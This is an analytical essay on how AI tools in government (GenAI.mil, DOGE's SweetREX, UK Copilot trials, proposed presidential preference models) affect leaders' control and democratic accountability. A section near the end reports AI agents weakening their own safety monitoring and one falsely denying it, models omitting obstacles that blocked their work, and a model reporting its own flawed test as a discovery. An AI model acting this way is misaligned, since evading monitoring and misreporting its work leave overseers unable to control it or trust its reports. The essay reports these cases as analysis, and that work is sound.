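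The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, is far larger. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin calls these daily users, but other reports do not. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's arrival more than six months earlier. In September the Pentagon's top AI official said that more than two million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About three million people have access, so a majority of the department uses it routinely, though one question a week is enough to count as a user.

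In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for officials named after the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes, Minister*. One of the tools, Consult, sorts replies to public consultations by theme. The Scottish government tried it that spring on more than 2,000 replies about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and officials who checked the results found them close to their own. The British government estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year across all consultations, but it based that forecast on a small trial.

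South Korea's science ministry has automated a briefing on AI news, Global Government Forum reports. Its own developers built a tool that searches foreign social media and other sources, and the ministry sends the analysis to other agencies every morning.

A summary can also introduce an error that its reader cannot detect. In an October 2026 letter to Donald Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited reports that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then found that the intelligence report had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The letter is a partisan document, but the problem it describes predates chatbots, which can make it happen faster. A commander who reads only the finished report cannot tell which statements a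 person has checked.

### Drafting reports and regulations

Pentagon officials have used GenAI.mil to write reports that Congress requires, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). This saves the department time, but it may not help legislators, who request these reports partly to make officials look into a subject.

Writing regulations is a harder test for AI tools. ProPublica, drawing on records and interviews with six staff members, reported that more than 100 Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of Gemini writing a proposed rule in December 2025. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to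 obey.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was not yet published. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear", but two of the administration's technology officials doubted this, and one called it marketing.

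Faster drafting would help a president only if drafting is what delays a rule. Agencies still have to answer public comments and defend the rule in court, where Trump's first administration lost most of its cases. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to find Gemini's mistakes.

A DOGE presentation leaked in July 2025 proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Staff at the housing department reviewed suggestions from SweetREX, a DOGE tool, in a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a guide for these reviewers, tells them to write only in the yellow cells and to explain any change as they would to a co-worker. A language model then works their notes into the draft rule.

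According to other instructions, which FedScoop obtained, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Officials who disagree have to enter their reasons. If a reviewer receives 500 proposed deletions and has time to study only 100, the other 400 go forward, whereas they would all fail if the default were to keep each section until someone justified removing it. An overworked official usually leaves the existing rule in place, but with SweetREX the official's lack of time favours the change the leadership wants. It is unclear whether the department has written or repealed any rule on the tool's advice.

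The Treasury has reported a similar tool, which identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI and that readers may not be able to detect it, so anyone who wanted to challenge a rule on that ground would not know which one to choose (Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026)).

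### Checking staff and documents

In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. DOGE staff at the office tested and used Llama 2, a Meta language model, to sort the replies, according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*.

On 22 February a second email asked employees to list about five things they had done that week. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three people who knew of a plan to have a language model judge from the replies whether each job was essential. Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses* reports that Musk denied this, so it was at most a plan.

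The idea of using software to read every employee's reply was plausible, because one person reading a million replies at one minute each would need about eight years of full-time work. But many employees never replied. The leaders of the FBI, the State Department, the Pentagon and several other agencies told their staff not to answer, although some of these leaders were close allies of Trump. The personnel office then told agencies that replying was voluntary. At the Environmental Protection Agency, managers sent employees model answers to copy. Faster reading could not overcome the agencies' refusal, and DOGE could have learned very little about anyone's job from identical answers.

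In April 2025 DOGE was reportedly also using AI to search employees' communications for hostility to Trump (Ivanova 2025, *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*). Employees who hear of such a search will be careful about what they write. Eddie Yang found the same problem in the data that Chinese censors use.

The clearest case of AI extending a president's reach is at the Department of Health and Human Services. Its office for children and families uses one tool to find grants, and another to find job descriptions, that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, write that the office hired the data company Palantir to scan all grant applications. No president could read them all, and officials who disliked the orders might once have let doubtful cases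 through unnoticed. Sanders and Schneier accept that agencies should comply with executive orders, and think much of the objection is to the policy rather than to the use of AI. They complain that the inventory usually describes a tool in a single sentence. It does not show how many grants the software has flagged, how often it was wrong, or whether an official looked at each one.

Ueland would like to do the same across the government. In a speech, he suggested using AI to go through executive orders and OMB memoranda to keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) predicts that AI will let presidents put their preferences directly into agencies' automated decisions, one of the ways he expects it to concentrate power in the White House.

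Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" tools, meaning those used as the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. They put 445 entries in this category. They reported a working way to appeal for only 16 of these and did not answer the question for 317, though they may have procedures they did not report. The definition is also narrow enough that an official who signs whatever the software recommends can say the software was not the principal basis for the decision. The health department, which has more entries than any other agency, classed two of its 447 as high-impact.

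### Chatbots as advisers

When Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to an October 2026 *Time* report quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026). American forces were already attacking boats that Trump said were smuggling drugs from Venezuela. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was there said Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many people would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month, celebrations followed, and he concluded that Grok was ingenious.

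The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. The chatbot's answer was also a fairly safe guess about an unpopular ruler, so one success is little guide to how far a president can rely on it. The meeting shows how easily a leader can get advice without going through a department. Trump did not have to wait for an intelligence assessment, but nobody in the usual chain of advisers had a chance to add that a celebration in the streets might not last.

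The House Democrats told Trump that the law requires him to keep all official exchanges with chatbots, including his aides', as presidential records. They asked for a briefing by 11 November on how the White House uses chatbots and whether anyone may enter classified information into them. Their need to ask suggests that Congress knows little about this use.

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the opposite. Critics worried about security, and his spokesman replied that Kristersson did not share sensitive information. A second opinion of this kind is useful to a busy politician, but he still has to read the answer and judge it.

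In September 2025 Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister, gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, and said it would take charge of public contracts to prevent corruption. The decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so in law he gained a duty but not another minister. That December a court put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest as part of an investigation into rigged contracts. An AI system that handles contracts still depends on the people who write its criteria and enter its data.

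In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a new office to draft and amend laws with AI, and predicted that this would make law-making up to 70 per cent faster. That figure was a target announced before the office had done any work. The country's rulers already face few obstacles in passing a law, so the plan mainly addresses the work of preparing one.

### Two British trials of Copilot

The most widely quoted evidence on time savings comes from Britain, where about 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it. If all 20,000 saved that much, they would save about 8,700 hours a day, the work of nearly 1,200 people.

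But the users estimated their own savings, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without the tool. Someone who likes a new tool may also overestimate the time it saves.

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months and examined the work more closely. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that 72 per cent of users were satisfied and that Copilot saved users time on written tasks such as summarising meetings. In observed tasks, users made presentation slides several minutes faster but the slides were worse, and they took longer to analyse spreadsheet data and got poorer results. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

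The two results are compatible, since Copilot may well save an official twenty minutes writing up a meeting while the department may still produce no more than before. The observed tasks involved few people, and the assistants of 2024 were much weaker than those now available, so neither trial is a good guide to how much time officials could save today.

### Why saved minutes are not control

Even an accurate figure for minutes saved would not show that ministers had gained control over their departments, because the time goes first to the officials who save it. They may use it for the minister's priorities, for the department's own, or to finish work earlier. If a department's officials disagree with the minister, they can use the time to prepare better objections.

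The savings may also come at a stage that causes little of the delay. Suppose officials take three days to write a paper for a minister, their colleagues argue over it for three weeks, and the minister reads it in ten minutes. If AI cuts the writing to one day, officials save two days of work, but the decision comes less than a tenth sooner because the argument, which nobody recorded as time spent on the paper, still takes three weeks.

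Faster drafting could leave a minister with less control. A minister who spends two hours a night on the red box can give ten minutes each to twelve papers. If officials use the time they save to send eighteen, each gets less than seven minutes. The minister would approve 50% more papers, and could reasonably feel more productive, while understanding each one less well.

A test of control would have to measure outcomes, such as how quickly a department acts on a minister's decision or how closely the final rule matches the minister's request. The researchers in Telangana did this when they counted how many farmers had received their money, instead of asking officials how much time the telephone calls had saved. A government could test AI the same way by giving an assistant to randomly chosen private offices and checking six months later whether officials had carried out more of those ministers'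 decisions than of other ministers' decisions.

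## Which limits AI staff could remove

An assistant in a private office helps one minister, but two American lawyers have described two AI systems that would serve the president across the whole executive branch. One would relay the president's preferences to officials, and the other would relay officials' information to the president.

### A model of the president in every agency

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks even the most studious presidents can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. His design starts with a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Officials would run their memos and draft decisions through it to see whether the president would probably approve. Even if the president had never thought about permits to build on wetlands, the model could infer an answer from his energy policy. Aides would regularly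 show him a few of the model's decisions and use his reactions to correct it.

Rozenshtein offers this as a warning, although he wants government to use AI. The law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned him about the details in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In one version, officials would have to clear each decision with an "oracle". In another, software would make routine decisions, such as those on benefits or import fees. It could, for example, score every asylum application against a standard that each administration could make stricter or more lenient.

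Goldsmith doubted that a model could predict a president's wishes in a hard case. His example was a second American strike on a suspected smuggling boat in September 2025, which Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it if it brought no bad publicity, and conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to do better than the officials who decide now. He expects it to help most with obscure matters, where no appointee is trying to work out what the president wants. Comparing the model with current officials is fair, but the president has said least about those obscure matters, so the model would have little to learn from.

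Goldsmith suggested that a president might prefer several models, some trained on the views of an expert cabinet secretary. The president would still be delegating to people he trusted, but their views would reach further down the executive branch.

### Automated enforcement

Rozenshtein also expects AI to let presidents enforce laws far more completely. He imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each one. The Constitution tells the president to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, and a president could argue that this permits or even requires complete enforcement. Enforcement could then be harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set penalties assuming that officials would ignore most minor violations.

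*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives an example from traffic law. Drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and the police usually let it pass. Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same from human drivers, and the company had to recall it in 2022 as a result.

A system that pursued every violation would end the selective prosecution that Robert Jackson feared, but a president could still decide which laws it enforced. Officials may also fail to act on the violations it finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of a fraud detection system that identified fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

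### One model in the Oval Office

DiNapoli (*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, 2026), an Army lawyer, argues that a president would gain more from drawing information up from subordinates than from pushing preferences down to them. He proposes a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), each connected to its own classified and unclassified sources. There might be one agent for each department, or one to write briefings and another to attack the president's plans. The president would question them all through a single hub. Keeping their data separate would stop one agent's invented fact from spreading to the others and make mistakes easier to trace.

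He imagines John Kennedy using such a system during the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. Better analysis might have corrected the estimate, but only if the government's files contained the evidence.

This design mainly eases the communication problem. Kennedy would have had a better account of the situation, but he would still have had to choose between a blockade and an air strike. A president could also save the time spent deciding by accepting the model's advice, and DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution would allow that. He also warns of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Human aides do this too, but a president who consults only a model has nobody else present to disagree.

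### The case that AI opens bottlenecks

Bullock and colleagues go further than either lawyer. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality and ask what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change. They define AGI as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

Bullock and colleagues describe two forms of government that could result. In one, a single large system makes as many copies of itself as it needs, and the copies work in parallel and share what they find. In the other, AI officials fill the posts of an ordinary hierarchy, each with defined duties, and work faster and more predictably than people. In both, human officials would mostly assign tasks and check results. Bullock and colleagues expect instructions to reach agencies with less distortion, but warn that very few people would end up in control unless designers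 deliberately spread it.

However many copies work in parallel, the leader still handles one matter at a time.

### What unlimited staff cannot speed up

Suppose a decision takes 100 hours of work, one step after another, and the leader has to do 5 of those hours personally. If AI staff did the other 95 instantly, the decision would still take 5 hours, so the process would be 20 times as fast. If the leader had to do 20 hours, it would be only 5 times as fast.

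In general, if the leader does a share *s* of the work and everyone else becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*s*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Speed of everyone else's work | Speed-up if the leader does 5% | Speed-up if the leader does 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 times as fast | 16.8 | 4.8 |
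| Instant | 20 | 5 |

Even a fivefold gain would transform most governments. But these figures are for a single decision, and the leader's hours also limit how many decisions he or she can make. A president with about 400 hours a year for running the executive branch could give 5 hours each to only 80 decisions, however fast the staff worked. Making more than 80 would mean spending less time on each or leaving some to others. Using a preference model is a way of leaving decisions to others, so its value depends on how often it gets them wrong.

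### Checking a million decisions

Suppose a model makes a million decisions a year and decides as the president would have in 97 per cent of them. The other 30,000 are errors. A president who reviews a random sample of 300 decisions should find about nine errors.

The standard error of his estimate is the square root of 0.97 × 0.03 / 300, or about one percentage point, so the margin is about two points either way. He could therefore be fairly confident that the model was right between 95 and 99 per cent of the time and had got between 10,000 and 50,000 decisions wrong. Reviewing the 300 cases at ten minutes each would take him 50 hours.

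Reviewing a random sample of 300 decisions would tell a president or minister very little about rare, grave errors, such as the deportation of a citizen. If there were 100 such errors in a million decisions, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require reviewing about 30,000 cases, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

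Aides could improve the odds of catching errors by reviewing more cases with serious consequences or cases where the model's confidence was low. This works only for errors somebody has thought to look for, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

By Rozenshtein's test, the model's 30,000 errors matter less than the number officials would make. If officials now gave the president's own answer 90 per cent of the time, the model would reduce the errors from 100,000 to 30,000. Nobody has measured either error rate. Officials in different offices also make different mistakes, while a model repeats the same one everywhere until somebody notices, though one correction could then fix it in every office.

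### Farrell and Shalizi's objections

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think such plans misunderstand bureaucracy. Farrell's Programmable Mutter post *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* describes the view they reject, that the main problem is lower levels failing to carry out the priorities of the top.

They argue that government goals often conflict in ways no calculation can settle. Their example, taken from Simon, is the Work Projects Administration, a job-creation agency of the 1930s that had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A model trained on speeches that praised both aims would have no basis for choosing which to sacrifice. Officials cannot calculate the right balance either, so they would not necessarily choose better, but somebody has to make the choice. Software could refer new conflicts to the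 leader, but each referral would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

A second difficulty is that AI summaries, like any others, leave things out, especially what is rare or new. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could also recover information that people miss, for example by connecting papers in a Nebraska field office with data from Florida that no official would have thought to compare. But The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that stronger models "fail more quietly". They meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when several sources are combined. A president would find such an omission harder to spot than a clumsy mistake.

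Officials would also learn to game the model. They could have subordinates write favourable documents for it to read, or reword a question until they got the answer they wanted. The centre could respond by collecting information that officials do not control, as Telangana did when it telephoned farmers. Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to know which side would gain, and there is no good evidence yet either way.

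They add that coordination does not come only from the top. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that much of it comes from offices adjusting to one another. AI could help with this, for instance by translating between the armed services, whose terms differ enough to cause serious failures when they work together. Farrell contrasts people who want officials to obey the leader more closely with reformers who want officials to have more freedom to solve the problems they see. He suspects the difference resembles the one between Soviet computer planning and Stafford Beer's ideas. AI staff could therefore make a government work better without giving its leader more control.

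### How well current systems do the work

Farrell and Shalizi also doubted that current models, or their near successors, would make bureaucratic trade-offs more reliably than groups of people. Progress in 2026 has weakened their more general doubts about the technology. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the best agent produced acceptable work on 15.8 per cent of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test began.

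Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

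An earlier round shows why 65 per cent can be worth much less than it sounds. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and it reported this as a discovery about the models. A minister who received a report like that might change a policy because of a badly designed test.

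The same researchers had already given some simple chart-making to AI because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Governments will probably also replace staff task by task, starting with clearly defined work that is easy to check.

### Agents that do more than they were told

AI agents can cause a new kind of control loss by doing more than they were ordered to do. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the cases arose in internal coding work and that OpenAI did not count them among its most severe incidents. The company thought the agents might simply have been too persistent,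 but had no satisfying explanation.

Human aides exceed their instructions too, as Ronald Reagan's did in the Iran-Contra affair. But software can exceed its instructions in hundreds of offices at once, and in these cases it also damaged the system meant to detect this.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these models took fewer improper actions than earlier ones in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions made these omissions much less common. An unreported obstacle can be worse for a leader than a refusal, because the task appears to be finished.

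### The limits one by one

AI staff would affect each limit on a leader differently, and would give new influence to the people who configure them.

| Limit | What shrinks | What stays | What moves to whoever configures the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time spent finding and comparing information | Decisions the leader makes in person | Choosing what reaches the leader |
| Span of control | The work of following many subordinates | Disputes that only the leader can settle | Defining what counts as a problem |
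| Control loss | Misunderstandings between layers | Vague or conflicting aims; agents that exceed instructions | Interpreting general orders |
| Personnel | The number of people needed for routine work | Posts whose powers the law gives to a person | Choosing and updating the models |
| Capacity | Shortages of readers, analysts and drafters | Hearings, inspections, court cases and unrecorded knowledge | Setting the standard for acceptable work |
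| Refusal | Quiet delay, and the number of people who have to cooperate | Open refusal by anyone whose action is still necessary | Deciding what the software will refuse to do |

Spans of control could become much wider, since software can monitor a hundred agencies as easily as ten. But AI agents also need supervision, and an official who once managed six analysts might manage sixty agents, with less time to check each one's work.

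The extra capacity from AI staff would help a president most where trained people are scarce. With AI staff, an agency that has enough lawyers for three new rules might draft all ten that he wanted, though it would still have to defend them in court. Installing AI staff also takes capacity. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the federal government could build a presidential oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agreed, and expected narrow uses such as asylum scoring to come first.

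Of these limits, officials' refusal to carry out orders could change the most. In 1972 the White House needed Johnnie Walters, the tax commissioner, to order audits of people on its list, and he did nothing. If software chose the audits, an aide with access to its settings might not need the commissioner. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracy depends on officials who can make moral judgements, even though Max Weber, its best-known theorist, compared it to a machine. Developers could train AI staff to refuse unlawful orders, but Rozenshtein says nobody is yet sure how to do this reliably. Whoever configures the software could also remove the restriction.

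### Who configures the system

Someone decides which of the president's statements go into a preference model and how much weight to give a remark from last year. Someone also writes the model's standing instructions, sets the point at which it refers a case to a person, and chooses which decisions the president will review. The company that supplies the underlying model makes further choices, and its updates may change the preference model's answers.

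A small change to software can have large effects. Suppose a program recommends refusing any asylum application that scores below 50, and an aide raises the threshold to 60. The program will now also recommend refusing applications that score between 50 and 60. A written policy with the same effect would have had to go to hundreds of asylum officers, some of whom might have objected or leaked it, whereas only the aide and a technician need to know about the new threshold.

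Officials who received the recommendation could not easily tell whether it reflected the president's wishes or the aide's. The president might not notice either, because 300 sampled cases could include very few asylum applications. He would need technically skilled people he trusted, and there may be few of them. Autocrats face a similar problem when they choose between able deputies and loyal ones.

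Existing oversight does not suit the work of AI staff well. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) notes that public bodies tend to govern AI through occasional approvals. An agency might approve a system in January and have no procedure for noticing that someone changed the system's instructions in March.

A president who wanted to stay in control could review changes to the settings as well as individual decisions. Spending half an hour on each of ten important changes a month would take only 60 hours a year. He would still depend on the people who made the changes to explain what they did.

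## Democratic responsiveness and arbitrary rule

If a president did keep control of such software, the government would follow his wishes more often, and on more subjects, than it has for any president so far. Voters would gain if his wishes matched theirs, but people he disliked could lose a great deal.

### The case for removing the limits

Voters choose a government partly for its promises, and their choice means little if the government cannot keep them. James Madison told the First Congress that "the lowest officers, the middle grade, and the highest" should depend on the president, and the president on the community. The Supreme Court quoted him in June 2026, when it let presidents dismiss trade commissioners at will. It also quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", which leaves voters unsure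 whom to blame.

When a president never reaches a matter, either an unelected official settles it or an old rule stays in force, whether or not today's voters want it. In a 2022 case about Covid vaccination at work, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned of "government by bureaucracy supplanting government by the people". The dissenters, who wanted to keep the vaccination rule, replied that the agency answers to the president and the president to the public. Bernstein and Rodríguez point out in *The Accountable Bureaucrat* (2023) that both sides assumed a government's accountability comes from elections.

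Some officials also resist on purpose. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) statement *I Am a Stalwart and I Want My Reward* accepts that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully, but argues that those who "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies replace democracy with bureaucracy. OPM's answer is Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of career posts that took effect on 9 March 2026. It covers about 50,000 employees, whom agencies can remove quickly for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026). OPM says the rule forbids loyalty tests and political patronage, but leaves agencies to write their own internal policies against such abuses (OPM, 2026). Unions are challenging the rule in court.

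Much of the harm from weak government has nothing to do with politics. When a public office fails them, people with money can hire a lawyer or a private doctor, while someone who needs a disability payment usually has to wait. The telephone checks in Telangana got money to farmers whom officials would otherwise have missed, without reducing anyone's freedom. One official told Bernstein and Rodríguez that the president "doesn't know anything about the Mine Act", the law on mine safety, and leaves the science of coal dust to the head of the mine safety agency. If that post is empty, or the agency has too few scientists, miners may breathe the dust for years longer than necessary.

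### What an election can settle

Elections give much less guidance than the democratic argument requires. Bernstein and Rodríguez describe them as occasional all-or-nothing choices. In Ashby's terms, a choice between two candidates carries one bit of information, and it has to guide thousands of decisions over four years.

A candidate can even win when each issue has a majority against him. This is called the Ostrogorski paradox. Suppose voters care equally about three issues and choose the candidate they agree with on at least two. The table shows whose policy each group prefers.

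| Share of voters | Taxes | Immigration | Health | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Smith | Smith | Jones | Smith |
| 20% | Smith | Jones | Smith | Smith |
| 20% | Jones | Smith | Smith | Smith |
| 40% | Jones | Jones | Jones | Jones |

A government can follow its leader more closely without getting any closer to what voters want. Suppose Smith beats Jones by 60 per cent to 40, but 60 per cent of voters prefer Jones's policy on taxes, on immigration and on health. If Smith had perfect control of the government, it would carry out three policies that most voters oppose. Real elections seldom produce such an extreme mismatch, and voters care about some issues more than others.

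The threat of losing the next election is also an imprecise check. In *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, the law professors Bhagwat and Brownstein (2025) point out that voters judge presidents on their general effectiveness rather than on single actions, and that a second-term president will not face voters again. Bhagwat and Brownstein still accept that presidential control provides more political accountability than independent agencies did.

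Elections give the least guidance on individual cases. Voters in 2024 had no say in which law firms the government would punish or which companies would get relief from tariffs. Robert Jackson warned of the prosecutor who picks a man and then has to search the law books for an offence to charge him with. Software could search the tax returns, permits and public statements of thousands of critics, taking only minutes for each. It could also find reasons to excuse the president's friends.

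### How officials describe their work

Bernstein and Rodríguez consider officials accountable if they have to justify their decisions to other people who can evaluate, challenge or override those decisions. This definition doesn't mention elections, so an unelected official who has to persuade a dozen colleagues could meet it, even though a president who issues an order without explaining it might not.

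Most of the officials they interviewed worked in roughly the second way. Career staff usually developed the options and political appointees chose among them, so each group had to convince the other. One appointee was very reluctant to overrule career staff and saw the job as persuading them to see a question differently. Another told nervous colleagues that she would take the blame if an inspector complained about a controversial policy. Agency officials also felt a stronger duty to their statutes than to the current Congress. *Working with Statutes* describes related scholarship that compares agencies to trustees, who owe loyalty to the people a law is meant to help.

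This kind of argument can catch mistakes before they reach a court. Bernstein and Rodríguez think a lack of support from civil servants probably contributed to the many court defeats of Donald Trump's first-term regulations. Independent judgement can also stop illegal orders, as it did when Nixon's tax commissioner put away the White House list instead of acting on it.

The interviews are weaker evidence about accountability than about daily routine, because Bernstein and Rodríguez asked no questions about accountability and drew their conclusions from the transcripts afterwards. Some interviewees recalled obstruction by career staff, who would "slow-walk" unwelcome projects near the end of a president's term, or call a change impossible when, as one interviewee put it, they meant "We've never done it that way and we don't want to". Nobody described this as normal or even frequent, which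 casts some doubt on the personnel office's account. But most of the interviewees had worked under Barack Obama, whom career staff had less reason to resist than Trump, so the interviews cannot show how common resistance has been since he left office.

Bernstein and Rodríguez also reassured readers that presidents would find it hard to control most policy as closely as Obama's White House controlled the health insurance rules, because doing so would take "immense resources in terms of both personnel and attention". This obstacle may not last, since AI staff could supply much of the personnel and some of the attention.

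### Whether limited attention protects liberty

Suppose a leader wants 1,000 things done in a year. Of these, 950 are lawful and useful, and 50 are abuses, such as an audit of a critic. The table compares four situations, using invented refusal rates.

| Situation | Useful actions | Abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 100 actions, chosen at random | 95 | 5 |
| Time for 100 actions, grudges first | 50 | 50 |
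| Time for all 1,000, and nobody refuses | 950 | 50 |
| Time for all 1,000, but officials refuse 80% of abuses and 10% of other orders | 855 | 10 |

When the leader chooses at random, limited attention prevents nine-tenths of the abuses, but it also prevents nine-tenths of the useful work. It prevents none of the abuses if he deals with his grudges first, as a vindictive leader probably would. Refusal by officials works much better because they consider each order before refusing it. The comparison may understate the abuses of a leader with unlimited time, because he could think of more people to punish, whom a busier leader would never have noticed.

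Franklin Roosevelt's shortage of time did not prevent the removal of people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, one of the gravest abuses in American history. In February 1942 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to discuss the proposal with Roosevelt, who was too busy to see him. In a telephone call on 11 February, Roosevelt told Stimson to do what he thought best. Eight days later Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and the government held most of them in camps.

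The wartime removal of Japanese Americans needed little of President Roosevelt's attention because it applied to a whole group, and nobody had to examine the evidence against each person. Other checks failed too. Attorney General Francis Biddle objected and then gave way. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders, and the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for doing so in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Roosevelt's lack of time may have made things worse, since a proper meeting would have given the Justice Department another chance to argue that the removal was unnecessary.

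### Strong states that stay free

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that a weak state protects liberty poorly. People are subject to feuds, local strongmen or oppressive customs if the state cannot enforce laws, and to despotism if it is strong and society cannot control it. Liberty lasts only in a corridor between the two, where citizens become better organised to restrain the state as it grows more capable. They call this competition between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can to stay in the same place.

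In their mathematical model, the state and civil society each decide how much to invest in their own power. When the two are closely matched, a little more effort can decide who prevails, so both keep investing. When one is far ahead, the other has little to gain from investing and falls further behind. The most capable states in the model are therefore those that face a strong civil society.

On this theory, AI staff for the executive need not threaten freedom if legislatures, courts, newspapers and citizens' groups gain comparable abilities. But earlier states took generations to build their tax offices and police forces, while AI might add as much capacity in a few years. The model suggests that if society fell far enough behind in that time, it would not catch up.

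The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the power of society well, and a country is easier to place in the corridor once it has stayed free. Being in the corridor also protects some people better than others. The United States had elections, a free press and independent courts in 1942, but the people of Japanese ancestry whom the army removed from their homes had few allies among voters, journalists or judges.

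### Refusal, leaks and time for the courts

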